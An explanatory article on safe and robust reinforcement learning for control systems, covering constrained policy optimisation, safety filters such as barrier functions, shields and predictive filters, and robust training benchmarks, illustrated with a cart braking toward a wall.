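| Generator scheduling | −197,258 | −236,553 (5.6) | −218,334 (9.2) |
| Grid batteries | −54,173 | −95,198 (0.02) | −90,266 (0.02) |
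| Product blending | 1,800 | 0 (190) | 0.03 (190) |
| Batch production | 364 | −31 (71) | −12 (71) |

On grid expansion and inventory, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian both found policies with no violations and a fair share of the optimal reward. On maintenance and generator scheduling, they came within about 20% of the optimum, or much closer, but still had some violations. On blending and batch production, they earned zero or negative reward and still broke the constraints. CPO did about as well as TRPO-Lagrangian on these tasks, so its poor results in Safety Gym don't carry over to every kind of problem.

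Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the failures to yes-or-no decisions, such as which machine runs which task, and to constraints that connect one time step with later ones. A small change in the policy's parameters may then leave the cost unchanged or change it sharply, but gradient-based methods depend on small changes having small effects. Reward can be misleading by itself. The weakest algorithm, a Lagrangian version of the older learner DDPG, scored −19 on grid expansion, apparently far better than the optimum of −268, but with a constraint cost of 689,140.

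The study also found that the costs of P3O, a penalty-based relative of PPO, changed markedly between the last round of training and the test on four of the problems. Meeting the budget in training is therefore weak evidence that the finished policy will meet it, even when the problem has not changed.

### Aiming for zero

Many of these industrial limits are hard constraints, for which the obvious setting is d = 0. Costs are never negative, so an average of zero requires zero cost in every episode, which makes the average limit a hard one. The Lagrangian update handles this setting badly. The rule becomes λ ← λ + ηJ_C, and since J_C can't be negative, λ can never fall, so every accident in training makes the agent permanently more cautious. CPO has a related problem, because any measured cost puts it over the limit and may trigger recovery steps that ignore the task.

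This fits the claim in *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025) that existing methods tend either to fail to reach near-zero violations or to become too conservative. The paper's algorithm mixes the direction that most improves reward with the direction that most reduces cost. It chooses the mixture so that each update achieves a fixed fraction of the greatest possible cost reduction, and it uses the rest of the step to improve reward. An agent trained this way keeps learning the task while it is still unsafe, which CPO's recovery step does not allow.

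*Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that no choice of update rule removes. A learner uses examples of violations to estimate which states are safe. As its policy becomes safer during training, it sees fewer violations, its estimates get worse, and the policy can become unsafe again. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observed the same scarcity in the logs of real systems.

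Other recent work focuses on how a policy behaves near the limit or how it gets back within it. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) builds the safety constraint into the trust region. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey) counters instability near the boundary with a penalty that grows as the policy approaches it. *CSPO* (2026) presents a Lagrangian-style method and reports that it returns to safety faster and earns higher reward within the constraints than leading rivals on navigation and walking tasks. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) splits the update into simpler parts that need only gradients, and reports better reward and compliance than its baselines on most tasks.

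*SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) moves a policy progressively closer to the safe set instead of trying to meet the budget in one step. Early in training, a learner has little idea where the boundary lies, so projecting its policy onto the safe side may put it in the wrong place. SafeMPO first computes improved action probabilities without using a network. These are guaranteed to be closer to the safe set than the current policy, and the network is then trained to imitate them. Mattick and colleagues prove that this kind of process converges to the safe set, and report that even its simplest version matches or beats highly tuned constrained learners. The proof concerns where the process ends up, so the policy may still break its limits during training. That rules out few uses as long as training takes place in a simulator.

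## Can a safety filter stop unsafe actions before they are carried out?

A safety filter sits between the policy and the machine. At every step it checks the policy's proposed action and replaces it if it would lead to a violation. Expected-cost methods such as CPO only influence how the policy tends to behave, whereas a filter can enforce a hard constraint even when the policy is untrained and acts at random. To do that, the filter has to intervene early enough, and how early depends on facts about the machine that someone must supply in advance.

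Take a cart rolling towards a wall at speed v, with brakes that can slow it by b metres per second every second:

stopping distance = v² / (2b)

At 2 m/s with b = 4 m/s², the cart needs 4/8 = 0.5 m to stop. If it is still moving at 2 m/s when it is 0.4 m from the wall, it hasn't touched anything yet, but it will hit the wall at about 0.9 m/s even under full braking. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, by Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026), therefore counts a state as unsafe once the machine has passed the "point of no return". *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) makes the same distinction between states that satisfy the constraints now and states from which the policy will keep satisfying them. A filter has to keep the cart in the second group, so at 2 m/s it must act no later than 0.5 m from the wall.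 This assumes the filter has the exact current distance and speed, with no delay or noise.

### A linear layer learned from data

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built a filter for machines that have logs but no written model. Let c be a quantity with an upper limit C, such as a temperature or the cart's position along the track. A small neural network g learns how strongly each action changes that quantity within one step:

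c(next state) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

The filter then looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal a₀ that keeps the prediction within C. Because the prediction is linear in the action, a formula gives the answer:

λ = max(0, (c(s) + g(s)·a₀ − C) / (g(s)·g(s)))
a = a₀ − λ g(s)

λ is again a Lagrange multiplier, but the filter computes a new one for every action. If the proposed action is within the limit, λ is zero and the filter leaves the action unchanged. With several limits, the formula is exact only if at most one of them restricts the action at a time. This condition could fail in a corner between two walls, though Dalal and colleagues saw no trouble there in their tests.

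The larger weakness is that the layer checks only one step ahead. If it checks the cart every 0.1 s and the cart is 0.21 m from the wall, coasting for one more step leaves 0.01 m, which is still within the limit. Stopping in that 0.01 m would take 200 m/s² of braking, fifty times what the brakes can deliver. The linear formula is worse because it predicts no movement when a = 0, although a coasting cart moves 0.2 m per step.

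Dalal and colleagues deal with inertia by adding slack, which means setting C short of the real limit. Our cart needs at least 0.5 m of slack. Choosing the slack therefore requires knowing the top speed and braking power, even though the layer was supposed to learn the machine's behaviour from logs. A fixed slack also wastes room at low speed, since the cart could stop in 0.125 m from 1 m/s.

In simulation, with suitable slack, the layer prevented every violation in all ten training runs on each of four tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship. The comparison method, which penalized going near the boundary, left a significant share of episodes ending in violations at every setting tried. However, the layer's result excludes violations during data collection. For each task, the network g learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions, which ended early if the object crossed a limit.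 On real equipment, a conservative backup controller would have to step in at that point, and Dalal and colleagues assume one exists.

They also found that a more accurate g does not always make a safer filter. When they held one random action for a whole episode instead of drawing a new one at each step, g's predictions improved but the filter protected less well.

### A shield built from a formal model

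*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what may happen over time. The rule might be "the cart never touches the wall" or "the valve opens only after the pump has stopped". An algorithm turns the rule into a shield. The shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by correcting only the choices that would break the rule.

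The algorithm also needs a model of the machine, usually a simplified one with a finite number of states. For the cart, a designer might divide distance and speed into cells and record which cells each action can lead to. The algorithm marks the cells where the cart touches the wall. It then marks any cell where every available action might lead to a marked cell, and repeats this step until it finds no more cells to mark. While the cart runs, the shield blocks any action that might lead into a marked cell.

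Larger cells make the shield rule out more safe states. For example, if a cell covers distances from 0.5 to 0.6 m and speeds from 2 to 2.5 m/s, the algorithm has to mark the whole cell as unsafe, because a cart at 2.5 m/s needs 0.78 m to stop. The shield therefore also keeps the cart from being at 0.55 m and 2 m/s, where it could have stopped. Smaller cells rule out fewer safe states, but many more of them are needed. With 100 divisions per variable, two variables require 10,000 cells and six require a trillion.

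### A control barrier function

A *control barrier function* h replaces the cells with a formula that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. For the cart, with d as the distance to the wall, a suitable one is

h = d − v²/(2b)

This is the room that an emergency stop would leave over. The filter allows h to shrink only in proportion to its size:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

As h gets smaller it must shrink more slowly, so it can approach zero without crossing it. The constant α determines how late the braking starts. If u is the acceleration towards the wall, negative when braking, then d changes at the rate −v and v at the rate u, and the condition becomes

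u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

At each step the filter finds the permitted action closest to the proposed one. The review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes this as a quadratic program, a small optimisation that minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. It takes that form when the action enters the equations of motion linearly. For the cart, whose only action is u, the optimisation just caps u.

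Finding h is the hard part. Setting h = d doesn't work here because d changes at rate −v whatever the controller does at that moment. A usable h has to account for the braking power. Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (*Safety Filtering While Training*, 2024) add that barrier functions usually assume continuous time and don't guarantee that the actuators can deliver the action the filter selects.

### A safe set from model predictive control

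*Model predictive control* (MPC) uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first action of the plan, and then plans again. Wabersich and Zeilinger turned it into a filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018). The filter accepts an action if it leads to a state from which some plan stays within the limits and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as standing still in the case of the cart. Model predictive shielding, a variant that needs less computation, simulates one fixed backup policy, such as full braking, and checks whether it would keep the system safe.

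Planning at every step may be too slow for fast control loops. Schäfer and colleagues instead use MPC offline to compute the set of all combinations of state and action from which the machine can still satisfy its constraints. During and after training, the filter moves each proposed action onto this set. In tests on laboratory equipment with a single axis of motion, the agent explored successfully and its policy converged.

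On the cart, the safe-set filter and the barrier function intervene at different times. The table gives the largest acceleration, in m/s², that each allows when the cart is moving at 2 m/s. The motor and brakes can reach 4 m/s² in either direction. The barrier uses α = 2 per second, and the safe set assumes a decision every 0.1 s.

| Distance to the wall | Barrier function | Precomputed safe set |
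|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0 | 4 (no restriction) |
| 1.0 m | −2 | 4 (no restriction) |
| 0.7 m | −3.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 m | −3.6 | −1.9 |
| 0.5 m | −4 | −4 |

The safe set lets the policy's actions through unchanged for longer than the barrier does, then brakes hard. The barrier slows the cart over a longer distance, which is gentler but restricts movement in space the task may need.

### When the braking figure is wrong

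Each design contains the braking figure somewhere: in the slack, in the moves between cells, in h or in the precomputed set. Suppose the brakes have worn and can slow the cart by only 3 m/s². It now needs 0.67 m to stop. If the filter starts braking at 0.5 m, the cart reaches the wall at

√(v² − 2 × 3 × 0.5) = √(4 − 3) = 1 m/s

If the brakes are 25% weaker than modeled, the cart therefore collides at half its original speed. The safety proof is still correct, but it applies only to a cart with the modeled brakes.

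An engineer can instead design for the weakest plausible brakes. If the brakes do deliver 4 m/s², assuming 3 m/s² makes the filter act at 0.67 m, which wastes 0.17 m, and assuming 2 m/s² wastes 0.5 m. Gradual braking also gives some protection. If the brakes reach only 3 m/s², the barrier with α = 2 still stops the cart in time because it starts slowing it at about 1.5 m. With α = 10 it starts at 0.7 m, and the cart hits the wall. The proof covers neither case because it assumes the full 4 m/s² is available.

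Real machines are harder to model than a cart. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), which presents a newer family of predictive controllers, reports that its assumptions about the safe set remain hard to verify and that constraint violations occurred in its own tests. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) see the models as the main limitation. Predictive filters have depended on physical equations or on Gaussian processes, a statistical method that needs a lot of computation when there is a lot of data. Frauenknecht and colleagues instead use ensembles of neural networks, which can learn complicated dynamics with little prior knowledge.

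*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) describes one of the better demonstrations on hardware. A quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, started learning in mid-air with a completely untrained controller. The filter stored its safe set and safe actions in look-up tables. When the quadrotor met a disturbance, the filter immediately took over and moved it out of the disturbed region. The quadrotor remained safe for the whole flight.

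### ATACOM: only safe directions to choose from

ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) gives the agent only actions that are meant to be safe, so that none needs correcting afterwards. Its developers Puze Liu, Davide Tateo, Haitham Bou-Ammar and Jan Peters explain it in Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) with a point on a sphere, which stays on the sphere if it moves only at a tangent to the surface. ATACOM treats the states that satisfy the constraints as a surface and lets the agent choose only tangent directions. A limit such as "stay at least this far from the table edge" is an inequality, which doesn't define a surface, so the method turns it into an equation by adding a variable for the distance still available.

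ATACOM needs a differentiable formula for each limit and a model of how commands move the robot. It also has to correct for drift, because digital controllers move the robot in steps. On a circle with a radius of 1 m, a straight tangent step of 10 cm ends 5 mm outside the circle. Two steps of 5 cm end about 2.5 mm outside, so a controller that updates more often drifts less. ATACOM also adds a correction that pulls the robot back towards the surface.

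Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated air hockey, with a simple planar robot and with a model of the Kuka iiwa, an industrial arm. Both robots learned good policies quickly, with low violations. The violations could not be exactly zero because the controller acts in discrete time steps, but the developers say they can be made arbitrarily small. The developers don't consider the remaining violations a major issue on real robots, whose measurements and motors are imperfect anyway.

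ATACOM can enforce constraints at each step, but its paper acknowledges that "we are not able to ensure long-term safety". The paper's example is a prey animal that avoids each predator but still ends up trapped by the group. The method can handle a fixed wall, but not a second vehicle that can corner the cart.

### Adaptive shielding: estimating mass and friction on the move

If nobody knows the braking figure, a filter might estimate it while the machine runs. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, consider machines whose mass, friction or similar properties change between episodes without the agent being able to observe them. Their shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions that neural networks have learned in advance:

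next state ≈ b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a)

Only the weights b₁ to bₖ depend on the hidden properties. The shield fits these weights to recent movements by least squares, which is quick enough to repeat during an episode, and the policy receives them as part of its input. The policy then suggests several actions. The shield predicts where each would lead and removes those that come too close to a violation.

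The shield uses *conformal prediction* to set a safety margin based on the errors in its recent predictions. With 99 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that is 3 cm, the shield rejects any action that it predicts will leave the cart within 3 cm of the wall. A new error should exceed the margin at most 5% of the time, provided that the new situation resembles the earlier ones. Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that adjusts the margin as conditions change.

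On simulated Safe-Gym tasks, they report that the shield balanced return and safety better than the methods they compared it with, including under dynamics not seen in training, for a modest increase in computing time. Their theory relates the shield's prediction errors to the long-run average cost per step. Because it covers only an average, it doesn't rule out a bad episode, which is true of any expected-cost constraint.

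The shield also may not correct its stopping distance in time. A heavier load shows up as soon as the cart accelerates, which leaves time for a correction, but worn brakes show up only when the cart brakes. If the first hard braking of the day is the emergency stop, the correction comes too late. A short brake test at low speed would avoid this, but the method doesn't schedule one, so someone has to add it.

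### Does an agent learn worse behind a filter?

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that an agent may come to rely on its filter. At 0.5 m and 2 m/s, the cart's filter turns every proposal into full braking, so training gives the policy no reason to propose braking rather than accelerating. The policy could finish training with a perfect score and no violations, then drive the cart into the wall at full speed the first time someone switches the filter off. A second objection is that the filter restricts exploration, so the agent learns a worse policy even for use with the filter on.

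*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), answers the second objection with a proof. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so the agent faces an ordinary MDP in which some actions have surprising effects, such as a forward push that results in braking. An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs of this kind also converges on this one. The proof also assumes a *perfect* filter, which changes an action only if that action could take the machine out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. Such a filter leaves every safe policy available to the agent, so the best policy with the filter earns as much reward as the best safe policy without it.

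The theorem applies to the policy and filter together, and Oh and colleagues state that the same filter must stay on after training. Under that condition, the policy can rely on the filter for all the braking and still be optimal. The proof doesn't cover filter failure, so the first objection remains.

This also depends heavily on the filter being perfect. For the idealised cart, a filter that acts at exactly 0.5 m is perfect. One that acts at 0.8 m is safe, but if the task rewards fast driving close to the wall, no policy using it can reach the best score. A perfect filter requires the largest safe set, and Oh and colleagues note that the standard numerical method for computing this set does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. Learned approximations can come close on small problems. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned set for a simple simulated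 vehicle covered 98.18% of the safe points that a numerical method had found. Guarantees weaken for larger systems. The filter in *FAITH* (2026), designed for high-dimensional systems, satisfies its safety condition only up to learning errors, and *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a safety certificate for linear dynamics.

Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, in which a simulated car had to reach a goal or drive fast around a circle. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action if the car could still reach a known safe state. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task. The other filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than CPO or an unfiltered learner. With either filter, final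 returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered learner, and on the circle task the agent with the simulating filter learned substantially faster and scored higher.

These are favourable conditions for a filter. The walls and obstacles stayed in the same places, whereas the standard navigation tasks rearrange them in every episode. A car, unlike an aircraft, can also always be made safe by stopping it.

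Other experiments also suggest that filters can help agents learn, because an agent that doesn't crash gets to practise for longer. Dalal and colleagues' spaceship tasks restarted after every violation, and only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach its target. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022), a simulated quadrotor with a filter converged after 400,000 training steps, the same as one trained without constraints, while an agent penalised for violations needed 2 million.

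Adding the filter only after training causes a different problem, which engineers call *chattering*. The policy keeps steering the machine towards the limit, the filter keeps steering it back, and the machine oscillates. Bejarano and colleagues attribute this to controllers designed without regard for the filter, so they train with the filter in place. The quadrotor tests in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* support this approach. With the filter on, agents trained with and without it both stayed within the safe region, but the one trained with it flew a smoother path. Training with the filter can take longer, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024), whose experiments include a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter. Training can take more hours even with fewer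 steps if the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at each one.

A controller that keeps adapting in operation must account for the filter's corrections. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) describes how the adaptive part of a drone's controller otherwise treats these corrections as errors in its own model and works against them. Its parameters then grow until they reach their bounds, which may make the aircraft less stable. Passing the corrections to the adaptive part prevents this.

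There is little evidence on how much agents come to rely on the filter. In videos of one spaceship task, Dalal and colleagues saw the safety layer correct the agent less often as training went on, because the agent had learned the evasive manoeuvres. Reliance therefore isn't inevitable, though one task can't show how common it is. A small penalty for every correction would encourage an agent to brake without the filter's help. A team can measure reliance before deployment by switching the filter off in the simulator and counting the collisions.

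## Does training on varied or hostile simulators make a policy robust?

A learned policy, like a safety filter, can fail when the real machine differs from the model used to develop it. Engineers rarely know the machine's exact friction, mass or motor strength, but they can usually give a plausible range, and robust training prepares the policy for that whole range. In simulation, this typically helps by a few points on a 100-point scale, and it helps less the more the machine differs from the simulator.

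### The average case and the worst case

The *uncertainty set* 𝒫 is the collection of possible system dynamics against which a policy is optimised. For a cart, it might contain three levels of friction between the wheels and the floor. A *robust Markov decision process* is an MDP with such a set in place of a single transition rule. Its solution is the policy with the best worst-case return:

maximise over π: the minimum over p in 𝒫 of J(π, p)

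Here J(π, p) is the expected return of policy π under dynamics p. *Domain randomisation* instead draws new dynamics at random for each training episode, which amounts to maximising the average:

maximise over π: the average over p in 𝒫 of J(π, p)

The two objectives can prefer different policies. Suppose training could produce either policy A or policy B, with these returns:

| Policy | High friction | Medium friction | Low friction | Average | Worst |
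|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 95 | 30 | 75 | 30 |
| B | 70 | 68 | 65 | 67.7 | 65 |

A has the higher average return, but B has the higher worst-case return. If high and medium friction are equally common, A's average stays higher as long as low friction makes up less than about 45% of episodes. The worst-case objective doesn't depend on how common each friction level is, so it favors B even if the floor is slippery in only one episode in a thousand. Choosing B is sensible if a return of 30 means a wrecked cart, but it sacrifices average return for little benefit if 30 means a late delivery.

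The ranking also depends on which friction levels the engineer includes. Without the low-friction level, A wins on both measures. If the engineer adds an icy floor on which A returns 5 and B returns 4, that one level switches the worst-case ranking to favor A. Conditional value at risk is a compromise that averages only the worst outcomes. Over the worse two of the original three levels, A averages 62.5 and B averages 66.5.

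### Why worst-case policies are cautious

Under the worst-case objective, doing well in easy conditions doesn't improve a policy's score. A policy that returned 66 at every friction level would score higher than B, even though B does better at two of the three levels.

The way learners compute the worst case adds more caution. They build up the value of an action one step at a time:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the minimum over p in 𝒫 of the expected value of the next state

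This update takes a new minimum at every step. It assumes *rectangularity*, which means that the worst dynamics can occur independently for each state and action. For the cart, the floor could be slippery whenever the cart brakes and sticky whenever it accelerates. No real floor behaves like this, so the policy is optimized for a harder machine than any in the set. Under this calculation, even B could score below 65.

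A *soft-robust* method replaces the minimum with a weighted average over the set. This makes the policy less cautious but gives up protection against the worst dynamics. The method differs slightly from domain randomisation, which keeps the floor's friction fixed for a whole episode, because averaging at every step is equivalent to letting the friction change at random from one step to the next.

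*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) tested robust and soft-robust agents on nine simulated tasks. Both agents acted in one ordinary simulator. At each learning update, they also computed where the same action would have led in three altered simulators, for example with three different pole lengths. The robust agent used the lowest of the three resulting values, and the soft-robust agent used their average. The tests used altered dynamics that no agent had trained on.

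The robust agent beat the ordinary agent on all nine tasks. The soft-robust agent beat the ordinary agent on eight, but never beat the robust one. The ordinary agent did no better with three times as many episodes, so extra experience doesn't explain the difference. Mankowitz and colleagues tried domain randomisation over the same three simulators on two tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a pendulum, and it did much worse than the robust and soft-robust agents.

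These tests suit the worst-case method unusually well. The ordinary agent trained at the smallest value in the set, while the harder tests used values beyond the largest. In one experiment, the set contained pendulums of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 m, and the tests used 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 m. If a longer pendulum is always harder to control, the worst case in the set will nearly always be the longest one, so the robust agent in effect trained mostly on the length closest to the tests. The ordinary agent improved when its simulator was closer to the test settings, but the robust agent still did at least as well.

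Scores on the pendulum also rose when the researchers changed the third length in the set to be closer to the test lengths. Robust training therefore still needs a good guess about how the real machine will differ from the simulator.

### A second agent that pushes

Nobody can list every property in which a machine might differ from its simulator. In *robust adversarial reinforcement learning* (RARL), the engineer doesn't have to. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that an error in the model acts like an extra force. A floor with more friction than the simulated one, for example, is like a force that opposes the motion. They therefore train a second agent, the adversary, to push the robot about. Whatever reward the policy π gains, the adversary ν loses:

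maximise over π: the minimum over ν of the expected return R(π, ν)

Training alternates between the two agents:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the policy against it for some iterations.
2. Hold the policy fixed and train the adversary to lower its return.
3. Repeat until neither improves much.

The adversary has to keep learning because the policy could adapt to a fixed pattern of pushes. The adversary's maximum force determines how cautious the policy becomes. With no force, the method reduces to ordinary RL. Too much force makes learning unstable, and an extreme amount makes the task impossible.

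The adversary learned well-timed pushes that random noise would rarely produce. When the cart stood still under a leaning pole, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so that the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with different random seeds. Hostile training did little or no harm to their best policies' scores in tests without any disturbance. On a simulated two-legged runner, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 against 5,093 for ordinary training, and on a two-legged walker 5,854 against 5,418. On a swimming robot and a one-legged hopper, the two scores were within about 1% of each other. The RARL policies also kept more of their return when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the ground's friction, neither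 of which had varied in training. This supports the idea that training against disturbing forces also prepares a policy for other modelling errors, at least errors in mass and friction.

*Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that the adversary can learn faster than the policy, which makes its disturbances too aggressive and training unstable. The paper's remedy is to make the training objective account for the size of the disturbances.

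A policy can also learn to resist one adversary and remain weak against others. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) tested for this by training a new adversary against each finished policy. RARL policies coped fairly well with simple noise on their actions, but policies trained against a group of adversaries did better against the new one. Training with a group worked only if each round updated just the few most damaging adversaries. When every adversary was updated in every round, the policy did badly even against the most damaging member of its own group.

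### Robust Gymnasium

The designers of most of these methods first tested them on disturbances they chose themselves. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a common set of more than sixty tasks, with disturbances to observations, rewards, actions or the environment. These can be random noise, deliberate attacks, or changes in the robot's body or surroundings.

One study tested PPO on a two-legged runner with Gaussian noise, at a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15, added to the observations or the actions. The noise was either present in both training and testing or first appeared in testing. PPO's return fell quickly as the noise grew, and fell most when training had contained no noise.

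Even OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, lost much of its return when gravity and wind, or the lengths of the robot's torso and foot, kept changing. On a walking task, the constrained learner CRPO deteriorated quickly under noise in its actions or its cost signal. PCRPO, another constrained learner, did better with such noise than without it, which suggests that moderate disturbance can help training. In another test, a large language model read the task description, the state and the reward, then supplied PPO with false observations. These reduced PPO's return more than random noise in the same range did.

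Gu and colleagues conclude that current algorithms often fall short on hard tasks, even when only one part of the system is disturbed. But they tested different methods on different tasks, so we can't tell from their results how much better a robust method performs than the ordinary algorithm it extends.

### RobustRLlib: how large the gains are

The RobustRLlib benchmark by Chen and colleagues compares 17 robust methods with six standard algorithms. It has 220 disturbance settings in its main test, 44 that isolate one source of disturbance at a time, and nine in a supplementary test that includes combinations. In the main test, the researchers trained each method with five seeds, froze the policies, and ran each policy for 20 episodes per setting. A score of 0 usually corresponds to a random policy, and 100 to an expert or another strong reference.

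The main test covers 14 of the robust methods on walking, manipulation, maze and driving tasks. Nearly all of its 220 settings change the dynamics, for example gravity, limb size, motor strength, friction or wind. For the three walking robots, the mildest level changes a property by 10% and the most severe by 40%. Robust methods outscored standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the most severe, and both groups scored lower at the most severe level.

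These figures overstate what robust training contributes, because many of the robust methods build on an already strong algorithm. Chen and colleagues also compared each method with its own base algorithm where they could. The table shows both gains in points, with 95% intervals for the matched comparison. *Online* methods train in a simulator, while *offline* methods learn from about a million recorded steps.

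| Type of method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the average standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, altered simulator (domain randomisation, RARL) | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 |
| Online, altered observations or learning rule | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 |
| Offline, altered observations or learning rule | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 |
| Offline, altered or added data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 |
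| Offline, learned model that generates possible futures | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 |

The last row shows how much the base algorithm matters. All three methods in it extend IQL, a strong offline learner. Their gain is 9.8 points over the average standard algorithm but only 2.5 over IQL itself, and the interval for the smaller gain includes zero. Two of the offline rows each rest on a single matched method, so they are weak evidence about the whole type.

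The online gains are more convincing, with some reservations. Two of the methods in the second row, ATLA and ATLA-SA, trained for about 5 million steps, while PPO, their base algorithm, trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues followed the budgets from the original ATLA work, but some of the gain may come from the longer training. ATLA-SA also has a recurrent memory that the PPO baseline lacks. Domain randomisation had no extra training, since it and SAC, the algorithm it extends, both trained for 1 million steps.

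Domain randomisation also faced a hard test, because most of the test conditions were outside its training range. On the walking robots, training varied gravity, limb size and motor strength by at most 10%, so only the mildest test level was within range. In one maze, training covered friction of up to 7.5 N and the tests used 10 to 40 N. A wider training range would probably have helped at the severe levels, perhaps with somewhat worse performance in easy conditions. The benchmark's results are therefore more informative about how well randomisation extends beyond its training range than about how well it works within it, which is how engineers would hope to use it.

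### A method's intended purpose is a poor guide

Chen and colleagues tested online and offline methods on the one-legged hopper in the same 22 settings, which included noisy observations, altered actions, weakened motors, pushes and delays. Domain randomisation on top of SAC was the best online method for changed dynamics, which it is designed to handle, and for delay, which its training had not included. ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that falsifies sensor readings, was the best online method for disturbed observations, as intended, and also for disturbed actions. Among offline methods, the best method depended on the source of disturbance.

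Both online leaders came first on the disturbance they were built for, so a method's intended purpose partly predicts where it does well. But RARL was also built for changed dynamics and did not lead there. Its settings may be part of the reason, since the adversary could push the hopper's foot with at most 5 N, whereas the test included pushes of 60 N on the torso. It is less clear why domain randomisation helps with delay. A policy trained with weak motors and heavy limbs may learn to leave some margin, which would also help when a command arrives late, but the benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

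A ranking based on one robot may not hold for others. The base algorithm also affects which method does well. SAC and similar algorithms, which reuse old experience, generally scored higher on the walking tasks, while PPO and related algorithms did better in the maze and on the racing track. An engineer choosing a method would learn more from testing it on the actual task than from the algorithm's name.

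### Small delays and combined disturbances

The delays in these tests are short. The hopper's controller acts every 8 ms, and the tests that isolate delay will delay observations by up to 16 ms or actions by at most one step. The combined tests delay actions by one or two steps.

Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online and offline methods, ATLA-SA and RORL, under conditions adapted from two robotics projects. On the hopper, a delay of 8–16 ms alone reduced the score by about two thirds. They explain that a late action makes a balancing robot fall, whereas another machine might only move more slowly. Changing the dynamics reduced scores even more.

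On a second task, in which an arm pushes an object to a goal, changed dynamics again lowered the score most. The changes were extreme, with arm segments between 0.03 and 32 times their normal mass, so a large drop is unsurprising. Moving the goal by 25 cm lowered the score by about a quarter.

With all disturbances active together, both methods scored less than half their undisturbed scores, and lower than under any single disturbance. This agrees with earlier measurements by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, although their agents had trained under the disturbances. The policies tested here had not trained with delay, so the results show that general robust training is a poor substitute for preparing a policy specifically for delay.

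### Success at the task is not the same as staying within limits

The safety tests use two simulated robots, a Unitree G1 humanoid that walks and a Franka arm that opens a drawer. Chen and colleagues compared ordinary PPO, domain randomisation, an observation adversary, and two methods, RAMU and SPiDR, that combine robustness with a cost budget. They trained each method with three seeds and ran it for 128 episodes per condition.

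An episode counted as a success if the arm pulled the drawer open by more than 30 cm, and as safe if the total cost of approaching or exceeding the arm's joint limits stayed within a budget of 20. Under dynamics outside the training ranges, domain randomisation and SPiDR both opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes. SPiDR stayed within the budget in 84% of episodes, while domain randomisation never did.

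A team that measured only success would have rated the two policies as equal. The gap arose because domain randomisation had no cost budget in training, so its training did not reward protecting the joints. The test can't show how much of SPiDR's advantage comes from its robustness, because Chen and colleagues did not include an ordinary constrained learner, such as PPO-Lagrangian, in the comparison. SPiDR also exceeded the budget in about one episode in six, so it does not enforce a hard constraint.

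On the humanoid, safety meant staying upright for 20 seconds while actions arrived 20–80 ms late. The two policies that scored highest for walking under changed conditions stayed upright that long in only about a quarter of episodes. SPiDR did so most often.

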